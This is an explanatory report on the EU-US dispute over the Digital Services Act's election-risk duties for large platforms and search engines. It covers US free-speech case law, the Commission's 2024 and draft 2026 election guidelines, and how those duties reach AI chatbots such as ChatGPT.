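# The EU–US dispute over online election rules and its effect on AI systems

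## What is the dispute about?

The European Union and the United States disagree about how far a government may go in making online companies protect elections. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. The US government calls such requirements censorship. Most of the companies covered are American, and a company that changes its rules for Europe may change them for Americans too. The dispute began over social media but now also involves companies that build chatbots, because chatbots answer voters' questions too.

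### The Digital Services Act and who enforces it

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It covers "intermediary services", businesses that carry, store or spread information that other people supply, from internet providers to social networks. It applies to those with a substantial connection to the EU, such as a large number of users there or advertising aimed at a member state, wherever they have their headquarters. A website is not covered just because Europeans can open it.

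Duties grow with size, and the heaviest fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). An online platform stores content supplied by its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. A platform or search engine can receive VLOP or VLOSE status once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Anyone who views content counts as a user, with or without an account. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, makes the formal decision, known as designation, and the heavier duties start four months after it notifies the company.

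The European Commission keeps a public list of these services. In November 2026 it had 28 current entries: 25 platforms and three search engines (Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT). Many, such as the clothing retailer Zalando and the hotel-booking site Booking.com, have little to do with elections, but the list also includes YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. American organisations own about two thirds of the listed services.

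Each member state appoints a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to enforce the DSA for services based in its territory, while the Commission has the main responsibility for the very large ones (Mattioli, 2025). So many technology companies have their European base in Ireland that the Irish coordinator is the national contact for 17 of the 28 very large services. Because the Commission takes the lead on all of them, an American company or the US government usually ends up arguing with the Commission when it has a complaint about the election rules.

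### What "systemic risk" means

The DSA's top tier of rules centers on systemic risks, which are harms to society that a very large service may cause or worsen. Article 34 sorts these risks into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being. Companies must assess the severity and probability of all four at least once a year, then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to address the risks they find.

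The DSA's wording on elections is very broad, covering "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on electoral processes. Its opening recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles, give examples for the other groups of risks, such as counterfeit goods or designs that may addict children. Recital 82, on elections, is a single sentence with no example, which gives some weight to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), a set of recommendations on elections.

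Legal content can also count as a risk to an election. Under recital 84, companies should look at information that "is not illegal" but adds to a systemic risk, and should pay particular attention to misleading content, including disinformation. This passage captures well what the American side objects to.

The same text also covers freedom of expression, one of the fundamental rights in the second group, so suppressing too much political speech is a systemic risk too. A company must therefore guard against doing too much as well as too little, and it makes the first judgement about how to balance the two. Independent auditors and the Commission check that judgement afterwards.

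### Two ideas of free speech

American law starts from the First Amendment, which bars federal and state authorities from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so a platform that deletes a lawful political post does not violate the Constitution.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority went further and treated such deletions as the platform's own speech. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could filter, rank and label posts. Justice Elena Kagan compared a platform's main feed with a newspaper's choice of what to print and a parade organiser's choice of who may march. On this view, selecting and ordering other people's messages is a form of expression, and a state may not override the selection to get a better balance of opinions. The Court sent both cases back without striking the laws down, because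 the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. It added, however, that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the main feeds. An American copy of the DSA's election duties would probably face the same objection wherever it affected lawful posts in a feed.

Officials can also get speech removed without passing a law, by informally pressuring a private company to suppress speech that the government could not ban itself. Americans call this jawboning. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) notes that the term can include mere persuasion, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* uses it to mean coercion.

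Under American law, officials may criticise speech as loudly as they like, but they may not threaten a company to get that speech suppressed. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the case behind both of those documents, a New York insurance regulator had allegedly told an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. To decide whether an official has made such a threat, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and any mention of consequences. By that test, a letter from the Commission to a platform it can fine would be somewhat suspect from the start. However, the First Amendment does not bind the Commission, and American courts accept consultation that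 is genuinely meant to help a company obey the law.

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) without applying the same test to social media. Two states and five users had argued that federal officials pushed platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The majority ruled that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case, because they could not tie particular restrictions to pressure from particular officials, and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

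President Donald Trump took the users' side on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with an executive order accusing the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights" by pressuring platforms. His Justice Department then settled the case in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, a settlement that the court can enforce, bars three federal agencies from threatening five named platforms with punishment to get the plaintiffs' protected posts suppressed. A Justice Department official said that it "proves such injustices are over". DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, objected that the decree contains no judicial finding of a censorship campaign, and that the two sides settled when they largely wanted the same thing. The decree's text supports her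 at least on the legal point, since the parties agreed that it was not an admission of any allegation. Earlier in the case, a district judge had largely adopted the plaintiffs' account when he granted a preliminary injunction, but the Supreme Court reversed that injunction in *Murthy* without deciding whether the pressure had been unlawful.

In September 2026, the same department asked an EU court for permission to support X's appeal against a fine under the DSA, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

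European law, by contrast, gives freedom of expression no automatic priority. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information, but the Charter also protects rights that can conflict with it, such as human dignity, private life, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. Article 34 of the DSA lists all of these rights together and requires companies to consider harm to each. Under recital 86, companies should still give "particular consideration" to freedom of expression when choosing measures to reduce that harm.

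The two systems also differ over who can threaten free speech. Under the DSA, a private company can endanger its users' freedom of expression, and public authorities can require it to guard against this. Under American constitutional law, only the government can violate that freedom, and a company that deletes a post is exercising its own right to free speech. The consent decree quotes an earlier Supreme Court opinion that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, while under the DSA the largest services should watch for disinformation.

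### Three things that "censorship" can mean

Much of the argument is flawed because people use one word for several practices, and evidence about one practice is of little use in judging the others.

Sometimes they mean the removal of illegal content. The DSA has no list of forbidden speech. Other European or national laws determine what is illegal, as the Commission explained in EUmonitor's *Questions and Answers*. Recital 12 gives illegal hate speech and terrorist content as examples, and clarifies that an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal merely because it shows one. Europe bans some speech that the First Amendment protects, so Americans may well object to particular removals, but their disagreement is then mostly with the laws that ban the speech.

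A platform can leave a lawful post up but show it to fewer people, attach a warning label or stop it from earning advertising money. The recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees, already promotes some posts and demotes others for commercial reasons, so it is hard to say what a neutral ranking would be. Recital 88 of the DSA lists possible measures that include correcting the criteria these systems use and making authoritative sources more visible. To show that such a measure suppressed a political view, a critic would need ranking data from before and after the change.

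The word can also refer to pressure on a company to change its moderation policy, the rules on which posts it removes, demotes, labels or leaves alone. Article 35 of the DSA explicitly lists changes to terms and conditions among the measures a company may take to reduce risks in the EU. But a company with one worldwide policy may apply the change everywhere, which gives European law an extraterritorial effect by altering what people outside Europe can post and read. A critic who makes this charge has to link a specific request to a specific rule change. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not establish a similar link.

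(Texas legislators used the word more loosely still. In their 2021 law a platform could "censor" its users with no government involved.)

### Why AI labs are involved

A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close, or what a party has promised on pensions, gets an answer written by an AI company's model. The company decides, through training and instructions, what the model will answer, refuse, cite or label. These rules are its model policy, and they work roughly like a platform's moderation policy. The comparison is loose because *Moody* was about feeds of other people's posts, and the justices did not rule on text that a model writes.

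On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than Bing. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expected large consequences for the leading labs' products and the EU's own rulebook, and thought that many of the open questions would be answered only during supervision. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission has meanwhile started to revise its election guidelines, and gives generative AI as one of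 the main reasons (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

The dispute also affects labs other than OpenAI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and X all run designated services and offer chatbots, and the Commission has been investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X, since January 2026. These companies also sell to Americans, whose government treats official pressure over online speech as a wrong to be undone. A lab can write separate election rules for each market or one set for both, but either choice may displease officials who can punish it.

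### Outline of the dispute

- 19 October 2022: The EU adopts the Digital Services Act.
- 25 April 2023: The Commission designates the first 19 very large platforms and search engines.
- 26 April 2024: The Commission publishes its guidelines on reducing risks to elections.
- 17 December 2024: The Commission opens proceedings against TikTok, twelve days after ordering it to keep data relating to Romania's elections.
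- 20 January 2025: President Trump signs the executive order on "Federal Censorship".
- 5 December 2025: The Commission fines X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA.
- 31 August 2026: The Commission designates ChatGPT.
- 24 September 2026: The US Justice Department announces that it has asked to join X's appeal.
- 10 November 2026: The Commission publishes a draft revision of the election guidelines, open for comment until 23 November.

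## What must platforms do before an election under EU law?

The DSA treats elections as one of the risks covered by its yearly cycle of risk assessment, measures, audit and public reports. It has no separate chapter on elections, and the cycle is the same whether or not a vote is approaching. Advice for the weeks around a particular vote comes mostly from the Commission's election guidelines and a voluntary code of conduct. In November 2026 the Commission proposed stricter guidelines, which could be ready in time for the French presidential election of spring 2027.

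### Assessing risks and choosing measures

Under Article 34 of the law (Council of the EU, 2022), companies must look for negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". The law defines none of these terms. Civic discourse presumably includes political argument between elections, so companies cannot look only at campaigns. They must assess the risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A video feed launched two months before a vote could need its own assessment.

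The assessors have to examine the company's own systems as well as the behaviour of its users. Article 34 lists the recommender system, content moderation, the terms and conditions, the selection of advertisements and the handling of data. The assessors must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages. An EU-wide average would hide the problem at a company that moderates German posts well but employs hardly anyone who reads Slovak.

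Two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), judged the second round of assessments partly by whether companies traced risks to the structure of their services or only to misuse by others. This is a sensible test because a company that considers only misuse will look for fake accounts and leave its ranking algorithm unchanged.

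Article 35 then requires the company to act on the risks it found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, from redesigning the service to marking deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but the company may choose among them or use others. The measures must fit the specific risks in the assessment, so a company that overlooks a risk will probably do nothing about it.

Some safeguards against this are internal. Article 41 requires platforms to have a compliance team that is independent of the business side. The head of that team reports directly to top managers and cannot be removed without their approval. Top managers must themselves review the company's approach to these risks at least once a year.

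### Auditors, researchers and public reports

An independent firm must audit each company at least once a year, at the company's expense (Article 37). The firm may not have sold the company related services in the previous year, may not tie its fee to the result, and must hand over to another auditor after ten years. It gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The auditor cannot force the company to change, but the Commission can read the company's reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

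Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. They can study anything already public on the service, in real time where technically possible, and so can charities and other non-profit groups. For non-public data, a researcher at a research organisation applies to the national coordinator in the country where the company is based, which is Ireland for most of the very large services. Applicants must disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.

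The second route is slow for an election. Once the coordinator has approved the researcher and sent a request, the company has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or believes that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. A researcher who applied when the campaign began would probably get the data after the vote, if at all.

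Article 42 requires platforms to publish, at least every six months, the number of people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language they cover. They must also publish their risk assessment, measures and audit report no later than three months after the auditor delivers its report. They may cut confidential passages from the public versions but must send the full ones to the Commission.

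### Fines and faster powers

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules intentionally or negligently (Article 74). It can also fine a company up to 1% of that turnover for giving misleading answers to its questions.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding whether it has broken the law. If the Commission decides that it has, the company must draw up an action plan that includes another audit. A company can also offer commitments while the case is running, and the Commission may make them binding and close the case.

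None of this is likely to finish within a campaign, so the Commission's quicker powers matter more before a vote. It can demand information, order a company to keep documents (as it did with TikTok over Romania), or impose temporary measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. Under Article 36, it can also require companies to act for an initial three months in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health. Election interference would not automatically qualify, and even in a crisis the company chooses the specific measures. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission was also preparing a protocol for major information manipulation incidents.

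### The 2024 election guidelines

The guidelines list measures for meeting the general duty before, during and after a vote. The European Commission formally adopted them on 26 April 2024, six weeks before the European Parliament elections. They cover national and European elections, as well as local votes and referendums if a company identifies a risk there in its own assessment.

The Commission recommended that companies set up a clearly identifiable team for each election, with people who know the country, its language and its politics, and skills ranging from fact-checking to cybersecurity. Their election measures should be working "at least one to six months before an electoral period", depending on the risk, and continue for at least a month after the vote. The Commission set no minimum for staff or response times, so two companies could both follow the recommendation with very different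 amounts of effort.

The most visible recommendation for voters is a panel, banner or link with official information on how and where to vote. The Commission also wanted labels from independent fact-checkers on false election content, in all EU languages, and clear marks on the accounts of electoral authorities and on government-controlled accounts. Some of the advice is meant to work before users see anything false, such as using short videos or games to teach people to recognise common manipulation techniques.

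The Commission's recommendations on recommender systems can conflict. Companies should give users meaningful choices over their feeds, with regard for media diversity, but they should also make election disinformation less prominent, for instance when fact-checkers have found it false or when it comes from accounts that have repeatedly spread disinformation. Demoting such content can affect lawful posts, and whether this restricts speech too far is part of the debate over censorship. The Commission also asked that the methods be clear and transparent, and that outsiders test the systems for bias and manipulation.

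Article 38 of the DSA already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what a person wants. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which the board of Europe's data protection authorities adopted in final form in September 2026, add that companies should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled one. While a user has the non-profiled version switched on, the company should also stop collecting data to profile that person.

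Companies should label political ads, state who paid for them and keep the label on when users share them. Influencers need a way to declare paid political content. The Commission was asking companies to adopt early what a separate EU regulation on political advertising has required in full since October 2025. The DSA also requires a searchable public archive of ads that shows who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people saw it. Companies must keep each entry for a year after the ad last ran (Article 39). A platform that bans political ads needs a way to check that none get through.

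The advertising rules are still unsettled in practice. On 4 November 2026 the Commission held a meeting to review early experience with the newer Political Advertising Regulation (European Commission, *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026). On the same day it asked for evidence to help it write guidelines on ad archives (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation*, 2026).

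During the campaign, a company should have a rehearsed emergency procedure that includes its senior leadership. It might need this to deal with a convincing fake recording of a candidate or a false message that polling places have moved. The Commission suggested spreading staff across offices around the world so that someone can respond at any hour.

After the election, companies should review how well the measures worked and publish a version of the review. It should cover how long the company took to respond to reports, how many people saw the content it acted on and how often users broke the election rules. These figures mostly measure activity and do not show whether voters were better informed, although the Commission also recommended controlled tests, in which some users see a new feature and others do not.

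### How binding are the guidelines?

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the DSA, but not for ignoring the guidelines. However, it warned in a press release, quoted in Lacourt's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024), that companies that did not follow the guidelines "must prove to the Commission" that their own measures were "equally effective". If it had reason to doubt this, the Commission could ask for more information or open formal proceedings.

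Article 35 contains no such rule about proof. Under Article 73, the Commission must find that a company has broken the law before fining it, and the company can then challenge the decision in the EU courts. The press release is probably best read as a forecast of how the Commission will use its discretion. A company that follows the guidelines can expect easier dealings with the Commission, and one that doesn't should have test results ready.

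The recommendations still put considerable pressure on companies, because the body that writes them also investigates and fines companies. A cautious legal department will treat most of them as rules, especially those that are easy to follow, such as showing a banner about polling stations. A company has more reason to argue that an alternative works as well when a recommendation would change its main feed.

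National regulators have a supporting role. The *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), published by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, confirms that only the Commission can enforce the election duties. The coordinators can arrange meetings between platforms and electoral authorities, publish advice for candidates and run exercises to practise responding to an imaginary incident. For snap elections, the Board advised them to concentrate on contacts and emergency procedures, since there is no time for the rest.

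### The draft of November 2026

In March, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on a letter in which French President Emmanuel Macron urged stricter controls on platform algorithms and a stronger role for member states. The European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, also called for a quick revision of the guidelines. The European Commission published its draft on 10 November. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* sets out five main changes, which the table compares with the 2024 text. FIMI, in the first row, stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, the EU's term for coordinated, deceptive efforts by foreign actors to influence public debate.

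| Subject | Guidelines of 2024 | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIMI | Procedures to detect and disrupt manipulation where the company has identified it as a risk | Early detection of coordinated fake activity, and action to dismantle the networks behind it |
| Recommender systems | Regular checks on their effects, choices for users, less prominence for election disinformation | Assessment of suspicious trends before they go viral, a test for manipulation before every national election, and a record of changes in the six months before a vote |
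| AI-generated content | Clear labels on deepfakes that remain when users share them | The same kind of label, and fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Rules against impersonation, and moderation that does not affect the equality of candidates | Dedicated channels to platforms, and swift handling of threats, harassment and impersonation for all candidates alike |
| After the vote | An internal review and a public version, with no deadline | A report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, and a public version |

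Several of these changes mainly sharpen existing advice to fight coordinated fake accounts and label deepfakes. The recommender record and the 30-day deadline differ because an outsider can check whether a company has met them. Nobody can easily check whether a platform has "regularly assessed" its algorithm, but an outsider can check whether it has a record of changes for a given week.

The record could also help settle arguments about political bias. When a candidate's videos suddenly gain or lose viewers, supporters and opponents often blame the platform, and at present only the platform knows whether its engineers changed anything that week. The record would show whether they did, but not whether the change affected the candidate's audience. If engineers give more weight to watch time in January and one candidate's audience then doubles, the candidate may simply have become more popular.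 Someone would have to compare users who got the change with users who did not to separate the two explanations.

In its summary, the Commission called the guidelines "content-neutral" and said they contain no request to delete lawful content. However, the 2024 text recommends making some content less prominent, which could count as censorship if the term covers more than deletion.

The draft meets Macron's requests only in part. It sets new expectations for algorithms, and national authorities would get the post-election reports. But guidelines cannot give member states the power to enforce the election duties, because the DSA leaves that to the Commission.

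The consultation closed on 23 November, after less than two weeks. The 2024 consultation lasted four weeks and drew 77 replies. The Commission does not appear to have published the new responses or a final text by early December 2026, so the 2024 guidelines still apply. In 2024 it approved the text 19 days after that year's consultation closed and formally adopted it a month later, once all the language versions were ready. At the same pace, the new guidelines would take effect around mid-January 2027.

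### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Companies can also show that they are reducing election risks by joining the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Online platforms and advertisers agreed on the first version in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022 with fact-checkers and civil-society groups. It contains 43 commitments and 128 specific measures (Code of Conduct on Disinformation, *The Code*). These include cutting off advertising money for people who spread disinformation, making political ads transparent, acting against fake accounts, and giving researchers and fact-checkers better access to data. In February 2025 the code had 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not X. Other companies have since reduced their commitments.

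The code has been part of the DSA's framework since 1 July 2025. The European Commission says that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, and that auditors will check the commitments each year. According to the Commission, the first reports under the new status covered July to December 2025 and had separate chapters on elections.

The code is still voluntary. Signatories choose the commitments they consider relevant to their services, must explain why they leave others out, and can withdraw from the code by giving notice. This weakens the code as a benchmark, because two signatories may have promised quite different things. But a company outside the code has to show in some other way that its measures are adequate, and it has to show this to the Commission, which also chairs the code's permanent task force.

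The code's most important part during a campaign is the Rapid Response System, which lets fact-checkers and civil-society groups report urgent threats directly to platforms. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* describes how it works. The system opens four weeks before voting day and closes one week after the election ends. Only non-platform signatories can report content, accounts or trends, and they usually include groups that know the country and its language. They must first use the platform's ordinary reporting form. The platform then checks the report against its own rules and decides what to do, if anything. The Commission provides logistical support, but neither it nor any other authority can report content through the system.

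For example, Democracy Reporting International, a civil-society group that has signed the code, reported 606 accounts across Germany, Romania and Poland that it judged inauthentic. TikTok reviewed them under its own rules and removed 414, about two thirds. This is some evidence that TikTok exercised its own judgement, but without seeing the accounts, nobody can tell whether the other 192 were genuine or TikTok was too lenient.

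The system has become routine. Before Hungary's election, a Commission spokesman described it as a voluntary way to flag possible interference quickly, Gript reported. When the Commission and the Board endorsed the code, they asked signatories to develop the system further, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

### A calendar for the French presidential election

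For example, a video platform that the Commission designated in April 2023 and that has signed the code needs an election date before it can plan for France. The French constitution puts the first round 20 to 35 days before the sitting president's term ends. Macron's term ends on 13 May 2027, which leaves only two Sundays, 11 and 18 April, with a runoff two weeks later if nobody wins a majority. A cautious company would plan for the earlier dates. If the vote takes place a week later, every date that depends on it moves by a week.

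| Date | What the company does | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | Completes its yearly risk assessment, including the French election | DSA, Article 34 |
| 11 October 2026 | Starts its record of recommender changes | 2026 draft |
| 11 October 2026 to 11 March 2027 | Sets up its French election team and gets its measures working, earlier if the risk is high | 2024 guidelines |
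| Before 11 April 2027 | Tests its algorithms for manipulation | 2026 draft |
| 14 March 2027 | Begins to receive reports through the Rapid Response System | Disinformation code |
| 11 April 2027 | First round | |
| 25 April 2027 | Runoff | |
| 2 May 2027 | Stops receiving reports through the Rapid Response System | Disinformation code |
| 25 May 2027 | Sends its report to the Commission and French authorities, and may wind down its election measures | 2026 draft and 2024 guidelines |
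| Late August 2027 | Completes its next yearly risk assessment | DSA, Article 34 |

The recommender record is the most awkward entry because the six months before the first round began on 11 October 2026, a month before the Commission published the draft. If the final text keeps the six-month period and applies to this election, the company will have to reconstruct the missing weeks from its engineers' own files. This may be feasible, since most large software companies keep some history of changes to their code, but an internal note between engineers is unlikely to explain how a change affected political videos. A company that expects the draft to survive would benefit from starting a proper record now.

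The draft has no fixed date for the algorithm test. If the company tests in early April, it will learn how the current system behaves but have no time to fix it. Testing in January or February would be more useful, with a shorter repeat test after any large change. The test should also cover the feed that does not use profiling, since its ranking may be easier to manipulate.

The one to six months in the 2024 guidelines are counted back from the start of an "electoral period", which can begin before voting day. France's official campaign opens about two weeks before the first round, so a company using that date should have everything working by late February. It also has to prepare for the two weeks between the rounds, when the contest narrows to two candidates and there is little time to correct a mistake from the first vote.

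In France, the company will deal mostly with Arcom, the media regulator and national coordinator. Arcom can bring the company together with electoral authorities and candidates and rehearse an incident with them, but only the Commission can take formal action on the election duties. Researchers who want unpublished data on the campaign would apply to the coordinator in the country where the company is based, or through Arcom if they work in France. They should apply well before the spring.

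The company should also expect some people to claim that the EU is using these rules to decide the result. Similar claims were already circulating in September 2026, when Euronews' *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026) rebutted one about a wider EU programme against election interference. Voters will have little official material to help them judge such claims before they vote. The company does not have to publish its August 2026 risk assessment until three months after the auditor reports, which may well be after the election, and its report on the campaign is due on 25 May, more than a week after the next president takes office.

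## Do the EU's election duties apply to AI chatbots?

EU lawmakers adopted the DSA six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law has no category for chatbots. The election duties can still apply to a chatbot or its output in three ways. The Commission can designate the chatbot itself, which it has done only with ChatGPT. A company can build a chatbot into a service that already has the duties, such as Google Search or X. And people can post a chatbot's output on a designated platform, which then has to deal with it. Many well-known chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude and the separate app for Google's Gemini, have no election duties of their own.

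### ChatGPT's designation

Online search engines must publish their average monthly EU users at least every six months, and OpenAI does this for ChatGPT search, the chatbot's web search function. The figure was 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Six months later it was 120.4 million, The Star reported in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

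The Commission took another ten months to act. In April 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models might fall under the DSA, but that the Commission had to analyse this case by case. When it designated ChatGPT on 31 August, OpenAI's latest user figure was 159.1 million, for the six months to March. The figure has since risen to about 185.6 million for the six months to September, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

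These figures exclude people who only chat, so ChatGPT's total audience in the EU is larger. Some of the growth may also reflect a product change. Users once had to choose a search mode, but ChatGPT now searches automatically when a question seems to need it, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. People can therefore count as search users without meaning to use a search engine.

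The harder question was whether a system that writes answers can be a search engine. The DSA's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts partly by searching the web, and called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". OpenAI did not contest this. The words "in any format" help the Commission's case a good deal, since they do not require a list of links. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) had similarly argued in February that people now use generated answers in place of ordinary searches and that the law should classify a service by what it does.

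The other available label was "platform", which suits ChatGPT less well because ChatGPT mostly sends each generated answer to one person. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests a further reason against that label. Platform laws usually protect companies from liability for what their users post (known as safe harbour), and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content. The label alone would probably not have given OpenAI that protection, because the DSA's exemption for hosting covers only information that users supply, but OpenAI's lawyers could have cited it to argue for the protection.

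### When OpenAI's duties begin

Reports differ on when OpenAI must start meeting the DSA's election duties for ChatGPT. The online summary of Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives a deadline of the end of November 2026, but the article itself gives the four months set by Article 33 of the DSA, which would run to the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027". The November date was a mistake, and OpenAI does not yet have to meet the election duties as of early December 2026.

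It will then have about three months before the French presidential election. Its first risk assessment is due when the duties start, so the assessment should cover that vote. Outsiders may not be able to read it until spring 2028, because the first audit can take up to a year and publication another three months.

OpenAI will probably have to repeat the assessment more often than a social network does, because major new functions must be assessed before launch. Slaughter and May pointed out that AI services change quickly through model updates and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. If OpenAI released a new model in March 2027, weeks before the vote, it would have to decide whether the change was big enough to need its own assessment.

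### Does ordinary chat count?

If a voter asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should cover the answer. It may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, according to Stan, who drew on reporting by Politico. That limit would be odd, because a chatbot has more room to mislead or persuade a voter when discussing that choice than when listing candidates.

The argument for covering the chat function as well rests on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of these systems. They argue that even if it is not one, OpenAI would have to examine how its model's design, from training data to the ranking of output, affects the information people get. But the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service,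 which suggests that it does not always treat everything in an app as one service.

A narrow reading, under which the duties cover only answers that draw on a web search, would be hard to apply to ChatGPT. The same model may search the web for one answer and write the next from its training alone, so the duties could start and stop within a conversation without the voter noticing. This reading would also give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT search less, although a model without web access is less reliable on current events, such as who has just withdrawn from a race. The wider reading therefore looks more workable, but the question is likely to stay open until the Commission starts supervising OpenAI.

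Some of the general duties are also hard to apply to chatbots. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI might meet the duty to offer recommendations without profiling by letting people turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. However, a person may reveal their politics during a single conversation, and later answers will draw on that. It is also harder to see what a recommender system has favoured when it produces one written answer instead of a ranked list.

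Researchers have a similar problem because their right to public data helps them little when most ChatGPT conversations are private. They could ask ChatGPT test questions themselves, but to learn what voters ask and what answers they get, they would need to use the slower procedure for unpublished data.

### Chatbots inside designated services

Google Search, Bing, X, Facebook and Instagram are already subject to the election duties, and all of them include AI features that answer questions. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could come under the DSA "if they were integrated into another service already designated", according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The company has to include the AI feature in the risk assessment it already has to do for the whole service, without a new designation or another four-month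 wait.

Researchers and regulators are already using this route. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, is using the procedure for vetted researchers to study whether the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results, called AI Overviews, take readers away from news sites. The Commission is also investigating Grok, a chatbot built into a designated platform.

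Whether the election duties apply can therefore depend more on where people use a chatbot than on the model behind it. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Google has to treat a wrong polling date in an AI search summary as a risk to elections under the DSA, but it has no such duty when the same model gives the same wrong date in the separate Gemini app, unless the Commission decides that the app is a system related to Google Search.

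### What the 2024 guidelines recommend for AI

Paragraphs 36 to 40 of the Commission's 2024 election guidelines deal with generative AI. They describe two kinds of harm. People can use AI to fake recordings, polls or events, and AI can produce false information without anyone intending it. The Commission asks for measures only as far as they are technically feasible, and wants companies to consider how the measures affect fundamental rights. Paragraph 39 recommends seven measures for services that people could use to create misleading content. From January, these services will include ChatGPT.

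AI-generated content and real footage altered with AI should be detectable, for instance through watermarks or metadata (information stored inside a file), especially when they show candidates or parties. Such marking works best for images, audio and video, because anyone can copy and reword a chatbot's text.

Answers about elections should draw on reliable sources where possible, such as electoral authorities, and must not misquote them. For text, companies should also show which sources the system used or give users another way to check the answer. A chatbot that has just searched the web can easily link to the pages it used. A model that answers from its training usually cannot identify where a fact came from, so the recommendations are hardest to follow in these conversations, which the DSA may not cover.

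The Commission wants companies to warn users that answers may contain errors and to suggest that they check an authoritative source. A permanent line of small print under the chat box would arguably be enough, though most people would soon stop noticing it. It also wants safeguards against false content that could strongly influence behaviour, and these take more work.

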